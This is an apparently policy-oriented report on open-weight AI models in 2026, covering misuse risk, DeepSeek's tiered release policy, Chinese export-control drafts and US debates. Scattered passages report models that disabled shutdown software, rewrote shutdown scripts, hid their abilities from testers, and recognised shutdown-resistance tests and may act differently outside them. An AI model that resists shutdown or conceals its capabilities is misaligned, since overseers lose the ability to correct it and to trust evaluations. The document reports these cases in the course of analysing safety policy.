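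This suggests that open models had done little additional damage by September 2026, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only about two weeks. Misuse of open models is also harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. A criminal running GLM-5.3 on a rented machine sends no requests to Z.ai, and the victim may be unable to distinguish the intrusion from one carried out by a human. The public record will therefore undercount cases involving open models, even if such cases become common.

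### Why biology is harder to judge

The lag estimates for hacking don't transfer to biology, as AISI warns. Researchers can test hacking by having a model try to break into a simulated network, but they can't safely test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Instead, they mostly ask it questions and compare its answers with experts'. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. Open models have probably reached a similar level since.

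To build a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as good answers. Much of the written knowledge is already in libraries and on the internet. Better answers add little danger if the main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, but they could add a great deal if a model can act as a patient expert adviser and help a beginner past each mistake. We can't tell from the question-and-answer tests which is true.

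Before OpenAI published its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it made one of the few direct attempts to measure marginal risk in biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and only slightly better in biology than the open models already available. This was the right test because it compared the worst version of a new model with what people could already download. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and open models have improved greatly since then.

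CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. That shows its safeguards are weaker, but not how much its answers would help an attacker. None of the attacks described above involved biology, and a single successful biological attack could do far more harm than a break-in at a company. Software makers can correct a flaw within days of finding it, while a vaccine for a new disease takes months at best, so defenders would have much less chance of catching up after a release.

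## What does open competition do to safety practice?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how long to test a model before releasing it and which requests it should refuse. Competition can affect both decisions. Critics of open release argue that free models push other developers, including those that keep their weights closed, to test less and let their models refuse fewer requests. Supporters reply that anyone can examine published weights, so openness makes poor safety work easier to expose.

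### Pressure on closed developers

Testing a model costs roughly the same however much the model earns, so testing is harder to afford when revenue falls. In the earlier example of a model and a cloud service, a free rival cut the closed developer's earnings from 16 to 10 even though customers preferred the closed model. If safety testing cost 2, it would take an eighth of the developer's earnings without the rival and a fifth with it.

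Open models also make it more expensive for closed developers to delay a release. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If a closed developer can charge a premium only until an open model catches up, an extra month of testing uses up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. When the lag was six to ten months, as AISI found for most of 2025, an extra month would have used up between a tenth and a sixth.

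Refusals can look pointless too. If a closed model won't write attack code, the customer can download one that will, and the developer loses a sale without preventing much harm. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model, open or closed, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce the decision, and to remain more protective than the competitor.

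The argument about refusals is weakest for the newest abilities, because no downloadable model can match them for several months, and refusing during that time preserves the defenders' head start.

Recent decisions by the leading closed developers also suggest that companies can slow down despite competition. According to Liu, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. Two months is a large part of a lead of four to seven months. But we don't know whether either company would have waited longer without open competitors.

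The effect of open models is also hard to separate from that of ordinary rivalry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hurry to beat one another even if nobody published weights. Open models add pressure on prices, but Kotasthane and colleagues judged in August that American laboratories could still charge a premium. Lost revenue is therefore a plausible threat to safety budgets, but there is little evidence so far that it has reduced them.

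Open developers face similar pressure, and DeepSeek's safety work has improved during China's price war. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in the company's latest model than in earlier ones, though the model could still disable shutdown software. Concordia AI also found a substantial improvement in V4 Pro. Both groups compared DeepSeek's models with weak predecessors, so their results don't show that DeepSeek's safety work matches that of closed developers.

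### What outsiders can check

Researchers who have a model's weights can test it without the developer's permission and see how it behaves after someone alters it. For example, researchers found that censorship had returned in a compressed copy of R1 1776, and they could compare versions of the model because its weights were public. To do a similar study of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, researchers would need special access from the company.

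Much outside testing doesn't need the weights, however. For its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI tested V4 Pro through an API, even though the model's weights are open, and compared it with OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights matter more for testing a model without its hosted safeguards. Anyone can do that with a downloaded model, but only the developer can switch off a closed model's safeguards, as American developers did for the British and American institutes.

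Access to the weights could also help researchers deal with models that recognise when they are being tested. In Concordia AI's evaluation, V4 Pro often recognised well-known tests, including one that checks whether a model resists being shut down. A model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere, and its answers alone don't show how differently. Researchers with the weights can look for signs of this recognition inside the model and try to suppress them. This method is still experimental, but it is a better argument for open weights than the number of people who could in principle inspect them.

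Inspection improves safety only if somebody acts on the results. An outsider who finds a dangerous tendency in DeepSeek's model usually has to hope that DeepSeek will train it out of the next version.

### Open weights and closed reports

A company can publish a model's weights and still keep its safety results secret. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report in the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had quietly tested its systems for the most serious risks. Anyone could already download DeepSeek's R1 model, but the company had not said what it tested or when.

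Sarah Sun, who runs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money. Experts quoted in the same article thought Chinese companies stayed quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. DeepSeek's later behaviour fits Sun's explanation. It took its first outside funding in June 2026, and within six months it had paid for a public safety evaluation and published a risk policy.

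DeepSeek has disclosed some facts that nobody could reliably learn from the weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek stated that the base model behind V3 was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately added synthetic data. DeepSeek admitted that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The statement appeared in the supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article, so this information came out through scientific publishing rather than the release of the weights.

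The Stanford report is part of an index that scored companies out of 100 in December 2025 for what they disclose about their models, including data, testing and use. IBM and DeepSeek both publish their models' weights, but IBM got 95 and DeepSeek got 32. The closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic got 35 and 46. The index covers much more than safety, but its scores give no reason to assume that a developer that publishes weights will disclose more about anything else.

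### How DeepSeek decides what to publish

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on the most serious risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to the Beijing News, the policy defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The four areas nearly match those in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, so European law may have influenced DeepSeek as much as its investors did.

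Under the policy, DeepSeek has to approve hosting a model and publishing its weights separately. A model that is safe enough for DeepSeek's own app may therefore be too dangerous to give away. For each of the four areas, its testers ask three questions in order:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available for this kind of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

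The second question separates a model that can deceive people from one that tries to. The answer to the third question depends on how the model will be released, so DeepSeek turns off the filters on its hosted service when it tests a model whose weights it plans to publish.

The testers then compare the model with the best downloadable models and the leading closed models. They place it in one of three tiers for each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall ranking doesn't decide its tier. A model with average general ability could still be unusually good at hacking.

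| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict use of safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

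A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In the analysis, its staff judge how much risk would remain after all safeguards and compare it with that level. For L2 models, they must prefer safeguards that keep working after release, according to 智东西. They also record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much risk the release adds, alone and combined with earlier releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability.

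DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but it does not need any outsider's approval.

DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them, which should make it harder for a product manager to influence the results. The managers on the committee must still weigh those results against the company's commercial interests. Liu doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when safety and profit conflict.

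The policy probably wouldn't have placed many extra conditions on DeepSeek's own V4 Pro. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested, which suggests an L1 rating in each. The stricter tiers will matter only when DeepSeek catches up with its competitors in at least one area.

### A threshold that rises

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the best open score is 65, so a later model that scores 64 is L1. That later model would have been L2 before DeepSeek's release, although an attacker could do the same damage with it in either case.

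Other companies can move the thresholds without DeepSeek publishing anything:

| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier of a DeepSeek model that scores 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| A closed developer improves | 60 | 95 | L2 |
| Another company publishes a model | 85 | 95 | L1 |

The DeepSeek model has moved from the strictest tier to the loosest, although the model itself has not changed. The company most willing to publish capable models decides where L1 ends for DeepSeek. If other developers copied the policy, one company without such rules could lower the requirements for all of them.

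Supporters of relative tiers can reply that releasing a weaker model adds little risk. Someone who wants to attack a company can already download the model that scores 85, so withholding one that scores 82 would mainly inconvenience honest users. They are usually right, which is why DeepSeek saves its most demanding reviews for models more capable than those people can already download.

The argument is less convincing when the weaker model has another advantage for an attacker. For example, V4 Pro is far cheaper to run than the more capable GLM-5.2, so a patient attacker may prefer it. A smaller model might also run on an ordinary computer, where no cloud company could notice how it was being used. Comparing only the models' abilities misses these differences, although DeepSeek's staff could consider them in the ordinary assessment.

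### What the red lines can stop

Only L2 releases raise the level of ability people can download. In the example, DeepSeek could publish models that score 65, 70, 75 and 79 in turn, each only slightly better than the last. If it relied on comparisons alone, it might accept every step, and the best open score would rise 19 points, from 60 to 79.

A red line can stop this. Suppose the committee decides that a downloadable model must not score above 72. The model that scores 70 could pass, but the one that scores 75 could not, even though the step between them is no larger than the previous one. The red line works only if the committee keeps it at 72 when the best open model improves.

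At L3, the policy also requires a margin below the line. That makes sense because nobody has experience with a downloadable model with such abilities, and if it tested only just below the line, better software around it could later push its danger over.

The policy still has a gap at L1, where it requires no red-line analysis. If another company publishes a model that scores 76, DeepSeek's model at 75 becomes L1 and no longer needs the analysis that would have stopped it. DeepSeek's promise not to release any model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable could fill this gap. But its staff would have to reject a model when a stronger one was already public and rejection would seem least useful. A red-line analysis for every open release would be a better safeguard.

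The red lines are also less fixed than the 72 in the example. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. With each model, it will publish a statement that lists the risks it assessed, summarises the tests and gives its reasons for the release. Outsiders can compare these statements over time, but may struggle to tell whether a more dangerous model passed because DeepSeek had better safeguards or because it had moved the red line without saying so.

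### Other ways to set the limits

Other companies were promising to set red lines before DeepSeek did. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These voluntary commitments encouraged companies to decide for themselves which abilities would be too dangerous and what to do if a model reached them.

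DeepSeek takes red-line categories from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to ChinaTechNews. The framework's first version, from July 2025, sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one that crosses the red line must have its development or release suspended. Neither line depends on what competitors have published, so the framework avoids the problem with DeepSeek's tiers, but no company has to use it.

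Before OpenAI published its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, it checked them against both a fixed limit and other open models. It asked whether a copy retrained to be as dangerous as possible would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that 2021 baseline is fixed, another company's later release doesn't make the same ability look less dangerous.

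| Rules | What leads to stricter treatment | Do other companies' releases move the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy | Reaching the best open or closed models, with red lines for L2 and L3 | They move the tiers, but should not move the red lines |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Crossing a yellow or red line | No |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS | Reaching "High" after hostile retraining, or advancing open models in biology | They move only the second limit |
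| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | A model's intelligence, and the kind and scale of its use | No |

OpenAI's retraining test was also stricter than DeepSeek's test without hosted filters, because it showed what an attacker could turn the model into rather than just how the published model behaves. No account of DeepSeek's policy mentions a requirement to retrain models this way. DeepSeek would learn more about the danger of publishing its weights if it added one.

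### What the Chinese government recommends

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is advice, not a regulation. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published it with the national computer emergency centre in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework warns that a defect in an open model can spread to all its derivatives and that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

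The framework proposes little to address the risks of open models. Sheehan and Singer found only a recommendation to assess more carefully how security flaws spread from them. For weapons, the framework recommends keeping sensitive material out of the training data, which would still protect a model after publication. For loss of control, it proposes circuit breakers and other emergency controls. A developer can build these into its own service but can't operate them on somebody else's copy.

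China's AI safety framework sorts risks into five levels, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. The level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A hospital or bank can assess these for its own system, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights can't know in advance how people will use them, so the grading is hard to apply to that decision.

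TC260's updated *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released a year later, describes the weaknesses of both closed and open models. Outsiders have difficulty auditing a closed model's safeguards, and users can't adjust them. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. The framework also describes models that rewrote shutdown scripts or hid their abilities from testers. DeepSeek's policy lists these dangers under loss of control, so the concerns of Chinese officials and developers now overlap considerably.

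China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that officials launched version 3.0 of the safety framework on September 14, 2026. Its advice could become binding through technical standards. TC260 published a draft plan for such standards four months after the first framework in 2024, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within a year of the plan. TC260 also invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks ten days after it released version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

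## Will Beijing keep its best models open?

By early December 2026, China had not stopped foreigners from downloading its best models. In October, however, the government proposed export controls that would require developers to get a licence to publish some of them. Officials promised to grant those licences almost automatically. Whether the models stay open depends on how long officials keep that promise and on whether companies still want to publish.

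### From the July meetings to Kimi K3

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three people who were not authorised to speak. Two of them said the limits could cover both closed and open models, and might apply only to future ones. Only one said officials had talked about making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The ministry and the companies did not comment.

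Ten days later, Xi Jinping told the AI conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took this as a decision to keep Chinese models open. He points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, and Webster thinks they had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models. Alex He, in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, adds that Xi's speech did not explicitly commit China to open models.

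On July 21, the *Financial Times* reported more consultations. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, these covered the transfer of training data abroad and whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 six days later, one day ahead of schedule.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| June to early July | The Commerce Ministry discusses limits with three companies | Unnamed sources |
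| July 17 | Xi praises both openness and control | Official speech |
| July 21 | More consultations come to light | Press report |
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights | The files themselves |
| October 16 | Two ministries propose export controls | Official announcement |
| October 22 | DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered open releases | Account linked to the state broadcaster |

Webster infers that officials did not consider Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped Moonshot from publishing it. That seems right, but they might decide differently about a more capable model.

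### Chen Bing's tiers and Huang Li's list

Several Chinese legal scholars want tiered governance, under which developers could publish weaker models freely while stronger ones would face review or stay unpublished. In May 2026, the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers there:

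1. For basic, general-purpose technology, developers would only have to file information with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

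The rule on vulnerabilities, taken literally, would cover far too many models, because any model that programs well can find some vulnerabilities. A workable list would need a threshold, such as finding serious flaws in well-tested software without human help. The rule on weapons is narrower but harder to apply, because biological dangers are difficult to test for.

Neither proposal has any legal force. The court published a summary of the discussion where Chen spoke, but that did not amount to adopting the tiers. Huang's research is not government policy, although a major state fund supported it. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have also written a "Model Law" on AI as a suggestion, without a request from the legislature. The head of the drafting group favours tiered rules.

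The idea of tiered governance has spread beyond universities, though. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained it to the general public.

### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to it (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until November 15, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Until the new catalogue is final, companies have to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, a rule that took effect immediately.

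This catalogue is part of Chinese trade law, unlike the scholars' proposals. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said the draft follows the idea of graded management. The draft resembles Chen's tiers but is much less strict about frontier models.

| Technology | Chen's proposal | Closest rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Filing | Most AI technology stays free to export |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | A licence, which is nearly automatic for open publication |
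| Core | No publication, in principle | A ban, for example on AI-driven technology for generating malicious code |

Some limits are numerical. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), which explains the draft, mentions training with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than 2 trillion weights, and abilities among the world's top ten. It doesn't explain how these criteria combine. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that exporting models with more than 2 trillion weights would need permission.

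A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so a successor of the same size would need a licence. GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits but has only 320 billion weights. The ministries partly deal with this by listing AI-assisted vulnerability discovery as a separate restricted technology. They would also control models of any size trained on data that the state considers important. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exempt because they are already public.

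The draft makes it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign customer. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would need an ordinary licence, unless the ministry considered the arrangement low-risk. If the company published the same weights, its licence would be nearly automatic, and the customer could download them. This makes little sense as protection against misuse, and more sense as a way for the ministries to supervise private technology deals without disturbing open release.

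The ban on malicious-code technology could matter more for open models, because a company can't get any kind of licence for a banned technology. If officials decided that the ban covers general-purpose models able to write attacks, developers could not publish them. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the proposal alongside the release of a model with this ability, but the spokesperson's answers leave unclear how officials would classify such a model.

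The temporary registration has already affected open releases. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered after the announcement and then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market to the company. It did give the ministry advance notice of the releases. That is its main use for open models, because the form asks for the recipient, country and expected price, which a developer can't sensibly give for a public download.

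The official accounts also support part of the July reports. The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted major companies, and Yuyuan Tantian says work on the draft began in the first half of 2026. The meetings Reuters described were probably part of preparing the draft. The national security law idea still rests on one unnamed source.

### What could push Beijing towards closure

Beijing's strongest reason to restrict open models would be an attack on China. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against Chinese infrastructure. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted in Shen (2026), thinks Beijing may find models like Anthropic's Mythos too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

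A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This reassurance applies better to Kimi K3 than to the much smaller GLM-5.3, which a criminal could run on rented machines. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 at the end of August, while the ministries were preparing their draft. If officials had a limit for hacking ability that summer, GLM-5.3 was apparently below it. A serious attack that used a Chinese open model against a Chinese bank or hospital could quickly change officials' minds.

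Political dissent is a less likely reason for Beijing to close its best models. Webster argues that the government already uses identity checks and surveillance to control how people in China reach a large audience online. A dissident with an uncensored model would still have to get past these controls.

Beijing may also have more secrets to guard if Chinese companies catch up with American ones. Alex He expects the incentives to shift from spreading the technology to protecting it. The government has already begun to protect AI companies. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, and in June it tightened its control over overseas deals involving Chinese technology. But it could block such deals and still let Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

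DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks publishing weights gives away little, because running a large model cheaply takes engineering skill that competitors can't download. That skill protects DeepSeek's profits better than it protects a national lead. If China published the world's best model, an American company with plenty of chips could run it well enough, even at a higher cost.

Companies could also close their models without an order from Beijing. Alibaba already keeps Qwen 3 Max closed, and Moonshot requires large hosting companies to negotiate terms for Kimi K3. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls proposed in the October draft would not cover foreign use through apps, websites and APIs, so a company could keep its weights in China and still sell access abroad.

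### The forecast for late 2028

Kotasthane and colleagues predict that Beijing will begin to restrict frontier models gradually, most likely in late 2028. They argue that restriction becomes rational only after three thresholds, crossed roughly in this order:

- **Consolidation:** the hundreds of Chinese developers shrink to between five and eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate.
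- **Lock-in:** foreign customers depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped.
- **Saturation:** American developers have lost much of their pricing power, and open models from other countries keep prices low without China's help.

They think consolidation is under way and lock-in needs another 12 to 18 months of growth in cloud business, which would put it between August 2027 and February 2028. They are least certain about saturation, so their date of late 2028 is more an informed guess than a calculation.

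The restrictions could take several forms. A developer might sell access to a new model at once but publish its weights six months later. If open models would otherwise be four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as AISI estimated for hacking, the delay would put newly published Chinese weights 10 to 13 months behind. Beijing could also require licences for models above a certain size or ability, have developers leave some abilities out of the published version, or give friendly countries better access.

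Parts of this happened two years early, although none of the three thresholds had been crossed. The October draft includes licences for large models and promises more support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July with 28 other countries. But the draft would license open publication almost automatically, so Beijing has so far proposed a way to restrict open models without restricting most of them.

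The early draft also gives reason to doubt that consolidation is needed. Only a few developers can train frontier models, so Beijing doesn't have to coordinate hundreds of them, and Reuters named just three companies at the July meetings. The number of developers hasn't prevented regulation either, since hundreds of models are already registered with the internet regulator.

The lock-in the forecast requires may never happen. Foreign companies can run Qwen without Alibaba's cloud, and they can easily replace an open model. A company that has built its products around Alibaba's other cloud services would find it harder to leave, but that could be just as true if Qwen had been closed from the start.

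Saturation would also reduce the power Beijing might gain from restricting access. Kotasthane and colleagues call the time that other countries would need to replace Chinese models the "compensation delay." A delay of 12 to 18 months would let Beijing bargain with access to its models, but if the delay were only a few months, users would switch and China would lose them for little in return. Saturation means that other countries are already publishing competitive open models, so the delay would be short. If Beijing waited until the third threshold was crossed before restricting access, it would therefore have given up much of its bargaining power.

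The delay could still be longer than forecast. American developers who build on Chinese models could keep using the copies they have, but would need another source of new base models if China stopped publishing them.

Kotasthane and colleagues compare AI with solar panels, which China kept exporting even when it dominated the market, because its manufacturers depended on sales abroad. The October draft complicates this comparison because it would add 12 technologies for making solar panels and their materials to the catalogue, but not finished panels. China can sell panels without teaching its customers to make them. It can similarly sell access to AI through an API, but it can't keep control of a model's weights after publishing them.

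This doesn't rule out restrictions in 2028, but it makes their timing depend less on the three thresholds and more on a security scare or a Chinese lead, either of which could come at any time.

### The case for staying open

Cheung and Wang think openness still serves Beijing's idea of security, which includes economic development and independence from foreign suppliers. It lets Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces run models offline and helps domestic chipmakers. At the Supreme People's Court roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty," but also worried that nobody could recall them.

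These benefits only require Chinese users to have the weights. In theory, the government could let a developer share them with approved Chinese organisations and no one else. That might work for a few ministries and Huawei, but much less well for thousands of factories, hospitals, universities and small chipmakers, because one leaked copy would make the model public.

Beijing has a diplomatic reason to accept this. Cheung and Wang describe access to models as the main benefit the World AI Cooperation Organization offers members, much as China's development bank for Asia offered finance. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. China would damage its reputation if it told those countries to build on its models and then withheld the next versions. Beijing could reserve new models for members, as Kotasthane and colleagues suggest, but sharing weights with more than two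 dozen governments would make leaks likely.

State media have also begun to defend openness on safety grounds. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let many more researchers and governments look for dangers and build safety tools. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address what happens when a test finds something serious in a model that people have already downloaded. The October registration gives officials a chance to object before people can download a model. Officials could use it much more without a new law by granting fewer licences automatically.

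## What can governments do about foreign open models?

A government can slow a foreign developer's next model, and it can keep its own agencies and contractors from using the current one. It can do very little about copies already downloaded. American officials spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to ban Chinese open models, and by early December they had not banned them. The European Union has no ban either, but its AI Act applies to open models wherever their developers are based.

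### What each tool can reach

| Tool | What it can affect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Training of future models | Models already published, and chips that developers use abroad |
| Licences for publishing a country's own weights | Domestic developers | Foreign developers |
| Duties on hosting sites and clouds | New downloads, and models on rented machines | Foreign sites, and copies on private machines |
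| Purchasing bans | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Country-of-origin labels | Companies that know what they use and admit it | Companies that hide it or don't know |
| Sanctions on developers | Payments, contracts and supplies | Free downloads |
| Funding for rival models | Customers who would accept a substitute | Attackers, and customers who still prefer the foreign model |

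*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, because chip controls take effect before a model exists. DeepSeek's founder has complained of a shortage of computing power, so chip controls probably slow Chinese developers. But Moonshot trained Kimi K3 despite them, and they can't affect K3 now that its weights are public.

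A country's licences for its own model weights don't bind foreign developers. An analysis in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. It adds that the controls would do little about misuse at home. Beijing's proposed licences are a control of this kind, so Beijing could do more than Washington to keep Americans from getting the next Kimi model.

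The US government has more power over American hosting sites and cloud companies. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have the Commerce Department require sites that share models to document where each model came from and scan it for known signs of tampering. This would help companies avoid sabotaged files, but a scan can't remove a model's ability to hack, and users could download models from a foreign site such as Alibaba's ModelScope instead. Rules for cloud companies would cover more users of the largest models, because few companies own machines that can run them.

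Trade blacklists limit the use of foreign open models less than their supporters suggest. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what American companies may supply to a listed firm. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans have kept downloading its GLM models. Treasury sanctions would forbid most dealings with a developer, but a free download involves no payment or contract. The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify.

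A purchasing ban is easier to enforce because the government is the customer. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. But officials have to know what they are buying. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a republished Reuters report, mentions that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

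### The 2025 rule that exempted published weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which limited exports of AI chips to most countries. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, points out that it excluded publicly released weights and so did not restrict most open development.

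The Commerce Department had two main reasons for the exemption. American export rules have long left published information uncontrolled, since requiring a licence to send someone a file achieves little if that person can download it. Officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open model. Like DeepSeek's tiers, this threshold would have risen whenever a better open model was released. A developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them openly.

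The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Older chip controls stayed in force, but no new general rule covered model weights. The Commerce Department could still require an individual company to get a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. A US Senate (2026) letter argued in August that this unpredictable approach gives companies more reason to adopt Chinese open models. That is plausible, but the Anthropic order lasted less than three weeks, and low prices are a more obvious attraction.

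An administration that wanted to license American open models would also face the constitutional question of whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says the answer is unclear and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system either way.

### The American debate of 2026

The administration had already considered and dropped four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

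- adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
- an order that companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that officials discussed sanctions, blacklisting and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were possible if Chinese companies had stolen American technology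 through distillation. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that it seemed certain some of these companies would go on the Entity List.

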